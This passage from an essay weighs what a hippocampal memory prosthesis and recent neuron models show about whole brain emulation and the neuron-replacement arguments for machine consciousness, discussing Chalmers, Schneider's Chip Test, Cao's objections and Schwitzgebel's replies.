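In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell to the same standard as the earlier network, but with about 8,000 parameters instead of about 10 million. Their model has around 20 internal memory values that fade at different speeds. It adds up neighbouring inputs on each branch before doing anything more complicated, much like the last row of the table. If each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the model needs about 16 million FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s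 for a whole brain. This is less than a thousandth of what the deep network needs, but still 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

The standard simple model, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, did badly on the same data. It just sums its inputs and lets the total drain away, and it scored 0.912 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect and 0.991 was the pass mark. This fits well with Song's position that a compact model can reproduce the spikes but has to be richer than the usual ones. But this is only one simulated cell, and the real cell may do things that the simulation leaves out. The saving also depends on giving the model information about which inputs are neighbours.

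Human neurons may be harder to emulate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, reports that a modeled human neuron could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes (local electrical events in the dendrites) at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron of the same type.

In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested whether this complexity is useful. They built networks from such neurons and varied the neurons' complexity while holding the total number of parameters fixed. The tasks were adding spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. Networks did best with neurons of intermediate complexity. On the text task, when the parameter budget quadrupled, the best network went from 512 neurons with 15 memory values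 each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

So complicated neurons may be a good use of limited resources, not just biological clutter. The same trade-off means a machine could use a larger number of simpler units instead. That helps with Carlsmith's question about tasks, but not much with emulation, which has to reproduce a particular brain's neurons.

### Advocates and sceptics

Emulation advocates were debating how much detail a brain model needs well before these results. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. Its estimates, as Carlsmith reports them, run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that tracks single molecules. In an informal poll at an emulation workshop, most attendees expected the required level to fall between a network of spiking neurons (10¹⁸) and a model of the cell's chemistry (10²⁵), though Carlsmith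 warns that they were probably not a typical sample. A spike-level model that actually replaced part of the hippocampus would be good evidence for the lower end of that scale.

A 2012 East Bay Express profile of Randal Koene, a neuroengineer who campaigns for whole brain emulation, presents the 2011 rat study as a sign that machines might one day carry out the brain's functions. It overstates the experiment by saying that a silicon part had replaced a damaged one. Koene was proud of having persuaded Berger, among others, to take emulation seriously in public, but he doubted that the chip stored meaningful memories.

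Koene's own plan has little in common with Berger's method. Koene wants to copy the brain's connections in detail and hopes that the higher functions will follow, even if no one understands how the connections produce them. Berger's input-output model ignores those connections, so success with one approach is weak evidence about whether the other would work.

Song has also presented the work to an audience interested in ambitious technology. Foresight Institute's summary of the talk, *Toward a Hippocampal Memory Prosthesis*, describes a medical device for bypassing damaged tissue and doesn't mention emulation. It reports that 30 to 50 percent of the signal was decoded accurately after 100 to 200 trials. The summary doesn't define that percentage, but it hardly suggests a near-complete copy.

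The sceptics in the 2012 article mostly object to something other than how much computing emulation requires. Jack Gallant, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had expected the prosthesis to fail because writing information into the brain is much harder than reading it out. The results impressed him, but he still saw no way to upload consciousness when nobody can define it. George Lakoff, a cognitive linguist at Berkeley, argued that thought depends on having a body, and that "the model of the weather is not the weather." Koene replied to the first point that a robot body could serve instead. The second point doesn't count against a memory prosthesis, because a model can make useful predictions without being the thing it models, as a weather model does when it forecasts rain.

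### Data and memory

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the causes inside the system, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent one. By this definition, the MIMO model, with its statistical kernels, is also a simulation. It may work well on the two-lever task and still fail on anything outside its training data.

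They also report that processing power is no longer the main hardware limit on simulating a brain the size of a mammal's. Large clusters of graphics chips have already run simulations of simplified neurons at close to the scale of a human brain. Memory and the speed at which data can move between chips are tighter limits, and Carlsmith deliberately leaves both out of the FLOP/s figures. At four bytes per coefficient, a whole brain would take 36 petabytes to store using the model in the fourth row of the table, and 180,000 using the one in the fifth. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who created the Izhikevich neuron model, once ran a brain simulation whose connection strengths would have filled 10 petabytes. Izhikevich didn't have the memory to store them and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

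Lack of data is an even bigger problem, and a faster computer wouldn't solve it. Zanichelli and colleagues write that no method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Many different sets of parameters often fit even good recordings equally well, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes. With 10,000 inputs and all their pairs, the MIMO model would have 450 million coefficients for one CA1 neuron, and researchers would have about 800 spikes per session to fit them to.

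Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details an emulation needs. They recommend studying it first in roundworms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, whose nervous systems are small enough for researchers to map the wiring and record the activity of the same animal.

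## What the prosthesis shows about replacing neurons and keeping consciousness

Even a perfect brain emulation would not settle whether the computer running it had any experiences. Philosophers address this question with the neuron-replacement argument, in which they imagine replacing someone's brain with artificial parts, one at a time, while the person keeps talking. They developed the argument without the prosthesis in mind.

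### The argument

Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, gave an early version in reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that running a program can't by itself give a machine understanding. Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing someone's brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. If Searle were right, the person would keep speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn found this hard to believe. Later versions are about experience rather than meaning.

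The roboticist Hans Moravec described the surgery in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to a summary, *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon measures the activity of the exposed brain cells and sets up a simulation that reproduces it. The robot then removes those cells, connects the simulation to the remaining tissue, and starts on the next layer.

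Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used neuron replacement to defend the principle of organizational invariance, which says that two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, have the same kind of experiences. Functional organization is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, whatever they are made of. The grain is fine enough if it determines how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough.

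The argument has four premises:

1. An artificial part can do everything that a neuron, or a small group of neurons, does for the rest of the brain.
2. Surgeons could repeat the step until no neurons were left.
3. The person's behaviour would stay the same throughout, including what they said about their experiences.
4. Consciousness wouldn't fade or vanish without the person noticing.

If all four are true, the fully artificial brain is conscious.

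If the replacement parts are good enough, the person's behaviour stays the same almost by definition, so philosophers mostly argue about whether consciousness could disappear unnoticed. Chalmers considers whether it might vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could end a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature has a jump like that. For the second case, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. Joe says the uniforms are bright red but experiences only a faint pink. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded.

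Chalmers distinguishes Joe from patients with brain damage who deny that they are blind, because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Searle suggested that a patient whose neurons were being replaced might realise they were going blind but be unable to say so, and hear their own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce these new, horrified thoughts, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before.

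In his other thought experiment, Chalmers supposes that a silicon copy of your brain would see blue where you see red. If surgeons converted your brain in ten equal steps, at least one step would have to noticeably change the colour you see. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon circuit from that step beside the natural one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the colour you see in an apple alternate, but you would notice nothing, because the rest of your brain would receive the same signals either way.

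Chalmers considers this absurd. Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, arguing that introspection could easily miss a real change if what reaches the front of the brain is exactly the same. Chalmers offers his thought experiments as reasons to find the principle plausible and accepts that they don't prove it.

### The prosthesis as a replacement part

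The prosthesis bears only on the first premise, that an artificial part can do the job of a piece of brain, and gives it some support. The model's predicted CA1 spikes preserved the difference between left and right levers, and rats could use an artificial CA1 pattern even when a drug had disrupted their hippocampal signalling.

The chip Chalmers describes is much more capable than the prosthesis. It receives and sends both electrical and chemical signals, and he would also replace the glia (the brain's support cells) if they turned out to matter. The prosthesis reads spikes from about one CA3 neuron in 10,000 and sends out electrical pulses.

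The device also leaves the brain's neurons in place. According to MIT Technology Review, the chip in the animal experiments stayed outside the head and was connected to the brain by electrodes. Its pulses stimulate living CA1 neurons, which then pass signals on normally. Even an ideal version that computed everything in real time would replace only the connection between two groups of neurons, and both groups would keep working.

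One detail in Moravec's thought experiment is closer to the prosthesis than Chalmers's chip is. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, the patient can press a button to try the simulation before the surgeon removes any tissue. While the patient holds the button down, electrodes override nearby neurons' normal signals with the simulation's output. The prosthesis did something similar when it stimulated CA1 on trials where a rat had encoded the lever weakly.

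But Moravec's procedure succeeds only if pressing the button makes no difference to the patient, whereas the prosthesis succeeded because turning it on improved memory.

### Who cites it, and for what

The philosopher Susan Schneider has written about chips and consciousness. In an interview with Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she says that Berger's laboratory has created an artificial hippocampus to replace lost function in people who can't form new memories. This overstates the results, since the patients' own hippocampi were working during the experiments. Schneider uses the device to show that the transhumanist hope of enhancing people with technology is starting to come true, and she doesn't present it as evidence that a chip can be conscious.

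She treats that as an open question in the same interview. She says that if microchips are the wrong material for consciousness, replacing parts of your brain with them would diminish or end your life as a conscious being, so you should be careful about adding even one. The Library of Congress post *25 for 25, “Artificial You”*, about her book of that name, also mentions artificial hippocampi as a reason such questions are pressing now.

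Big Think connects Berger's device with a different idea of Chalmers's, the "extended mind", which he proposed with Andy Clark in 1998. On this view, a computer that works closely with someone's brain can count as part of their mind. The claim is about where a mind ends, so the added part can be something without experiences, such as a notebook that extends your memory.

Other writers describe devices much like the prosthesis but don't base their arguments on it. *Replacing Neurons*, a 2010 Boston University blog post, describes a thought experiment in which a computer model connected through thousands of electrodes replaces MT, a brain area needed for seeing motion. The blogger is tempted to say that perception wouldn't change but notes that there is no direct evidence either way. The post mentions the Blue Brain Project, a large simulation of cortex, but not Berger.

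In *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, Benitez, Pennartz and Senn imagine a child with a movement disorder who receives a neuromorphic implant, whose hardware imitates spiking neurons. The implant learns alongside the child's brain and takes on more and more functions, and engineers later copy what it has learned into a robot. Benitez and colleagues argue that it would be hard to rule out consciousness in the robot. The scenario is a response to Thomas Fuchs, who objects that chips are so unlike neurons that surgeons couldn't faithfully replace even the first neuron. Their reply to him relies on progress in neuromorphic hardware and flexible electronics, so the results of the memory experiments neither strengthen nor weaken it.

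### Consciousness without a hippocampus

If engineers built a complete artificial hippocampus and a patient who received one felt as conscious as ever, this would be very little evidence that silicon can support consciousness, because people stay conscious without a hippocampus. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus, H.M. could no longer form memories of new events, but he lived for another 55 years, held conversations and took part in a great deal of research. He would still have been conscious if the surgeons had filled the gap with plastic, and nobody would have taken this as evidence that plastic can support experience.

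A better test would use a region whose loss removes some kind of experience. Area MT is a candidate, since people who lose it have trouble seeing motion. If a chip in its place restored the experience of motion, the result would at least be relevant.

The hippocampus might also provide a test of this kind. Someone who vividly recalls yesterday's dinner is having an experience that H.M. couldn't have. If an implant gave a patient such recollections again, it would show that artificial signals can lead to conscious experience. But the experience might arise entirely in the living cortex that receives those signals, just as an artificial eye could let a blind person see without the eye itself having any visual experience.

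None of the studies so far shows even that, because they measured memory performance. A patient might choose the right image because of a vivid recollection, a vague sense of familiarity or a lucky guess, and the score would be the same.

### Can anything but a neuron do a neuron's job?

Berger once told Popular Science that brain cells are "nothing but leaky bags of salt solution". The philosopher Rosa Cao thinks that they do far more than this suggests, and doubts that silicon could reproduce all of it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, summarises her reasons:

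- The lengths of a neuron's branches affect when signals arrive, and small differences in timing can have large effects.
- A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond differently to different chemicals.
- Nitric oxide carries signals by spreading straight through cell membranes and acting on structures inside the cell.
- Blood flow and glia influence how neurons behave.
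- Many changes build up inside a neuron without causing a spike at the time.

A part that matched all of this would probably have to be another biological neuron. Schwitzgebel agrees and concludes that we probably can't make silicon substitutes that preserve everything relevant to behaviour.

Functionalists, who think that mental states depend on what a system's parts do rather than what they are made of, can reply that only the signals a neuron passes on to other cells matter. Song holds a similar view, that a model of a neuron's spiking would be enough. A chip could replace a long axon with a programmed delay, and a slow chemical change with a number in memory. Pylyshyn argued more generally against Searle in 1980 that whatever level of detail turns out to matter, engineers can simulate it in some other material.

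This deals with some of Cao's examples better than others. Nitric oxide passes between cells, so it counts as a signal by the functionalist's own standard, and a chip that only sends spikes would leave it out. Slow changes inside a neuron affect its later spikes, so a replacement would have to track them for as long as they last. The MIMO model doesn't do this, since its kernels cover only the previous two seconds. The prosthesis therefore can't refute Cao. It worked without sending chemical signals, but the living cells around it still sent them.

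Still, Cao's list is better evidence that replacing neurons is difficult than that it is impossible. A replacement doesn't have to be exact, because real neurons vary too. Chalmers notes that the brain's molecules change all the time while its functions stay fairly stable. An artificial neuron would only need to stay within the range of variation that the rest of the brain can tolerate. Nobody knows how wide that range is, and improving a rat's choice between two levers with coarse pulses is a very weak test of it.

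Chalmers's principle could still be true if Cao is right. Chalmers accepts that if silicon can't do what neurons do, then no silicon system has the same organization as a brain, and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also notes that the principle is compatible with a world where only neurons, glia and similar materials can have the organization that consciousness needs. Someone could therefore accept Chalmers's fading qualia argument and still doubt that a brain made of chips is possible.

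Schwitzgebel reports a different objection from the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson, who argue that consciousness requires autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually rebuild their own parts and maintain a boundary with the world. A chip could send all the right signals without doing this. If Seth and Thompson are right, a person's consciousness could disappear during the replacement while their behaviour stayed the same, so the argument would fail even if every part worked perfectly. The prosthesis is far from autopoietic, since researchers need to refit its model every few weeks.

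Schwitzgebel isn't convinced that consciousness requires autopoiesis, because advocates of this view haven't explained in any depth why it would. He also thinks a machine might have autopoiesis, such as a solar-powered robot that looks for energy, finds its own faulty parts and makes or orders new ones. He concedes that the robot wouldn't constantly rebuild itself at the chemical level, as cells do. The robot is therefore a weak counterexample for anyone who thinks this chemistry is what matters.

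### Schneider's Chip Test

Schneider proposes an experiment, the Chip Test, to find out whether chips can support consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe it in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Doctors suppress the natural activity in one small part of a person's brain and let a chip take over. The person then introspects to check whether any part of their experience is missing. The doctors stop if something is missing and otherwise move on to the next part. The test succeeds fully if they can replace the whole brain this way.

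Each chip has to be smaller than any region that is crucial in a theory of consciousness, so that losses show up gradually. Schneider would count only a long record of failures against silicon, since a single failure might just mean that the chip was badly made.

Of the prosthesis experiments, the drug experiment in rats comes closest to testing whether consciousness survives the replacement of neurons. But the device replayed stored patterns, the rats couldn't describe their experience, and an animal can be conscious without its hippocampus.

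Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test has an "audience problem". It is for people who worry that someone with a silicon brain might sincerely say "I'm still conscious" and be wrong. But those people should also distrust the same words from someone whose brain is half silicon. Most people who would believe the half-silicon person already believe that silicon brains can be conscious, so they don't need the test.

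They give the example of a brain region that normally produces the feeling of thirst. When the person introspects, another part of the brain sends this region a query and gets a signal back. If a chip replaces the region and works properly, it will return the same signal. The person will conclude that they still feel thirsty, whether or not they do.

Schneider trusts the early reports because she thinks replacing one small part is unlikely to destroy someone's consciousness or intelligence. Udell and Schwitzgebel answer that the loss might come late in the process, when the brain is mostly silicon, and that people can slide into an error more easily when the change is slow. Even if genuine introspection can't be wrong, as some philosophers hold, a sceptic can still reject the test by doubting that the person is still introspecting.

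The objection seems right, and there is a simpler argument for it. If the chip sends exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the person can't report a loss, so any reported loss means that the chip sent something different. Either way, the doctors learn about the chip's output but not about whether the chip itself supports experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel still see some value in this kind of check. Some theorists think that consciousness depends on how the brain is organized at a middle scale, and gradual replacement might reveal errors at that scale that a finished machine's behaviour would hide.

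Chalmers wrote that there would be no point in running his switch experiment, because he already knew that he would report a constant shade of red. He thinks it would be hard to seriously dispute this report, but a sceptic would expect the same report even if his experience had changed. A perfect prosthesis wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what the patient would say.

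### Consciousness in other materials

Schwitzgebel rejects the replacement argument, but he doesn't think consciousness needs human neurons. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and most astrobiologists expect complex life to have evolved somewhere else. It would be suspiciously lucky if Earth had the only conscious beings, and beings elsewhere are unlikely to share biological details such as our ion channels. So consciousness probably doesn't depend on those details.

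Schwitzgebel points out that the alien case doesn't show that silicon chips can be conscious, because evolution may always arrive at some feature that chips lack. But the case does separate two questions that the replacement argument ties together, whether a part can replace our neurons and whether a system made of such parts can be conscious. The aliens could be conscious even though their cells probably couldn't replace ours, any more than a part from one make of engine will fit another. Likewise, if engineers failed completely to replace hippocampal tissue, that wouldn't show that a machine of some other design can't be conscious.
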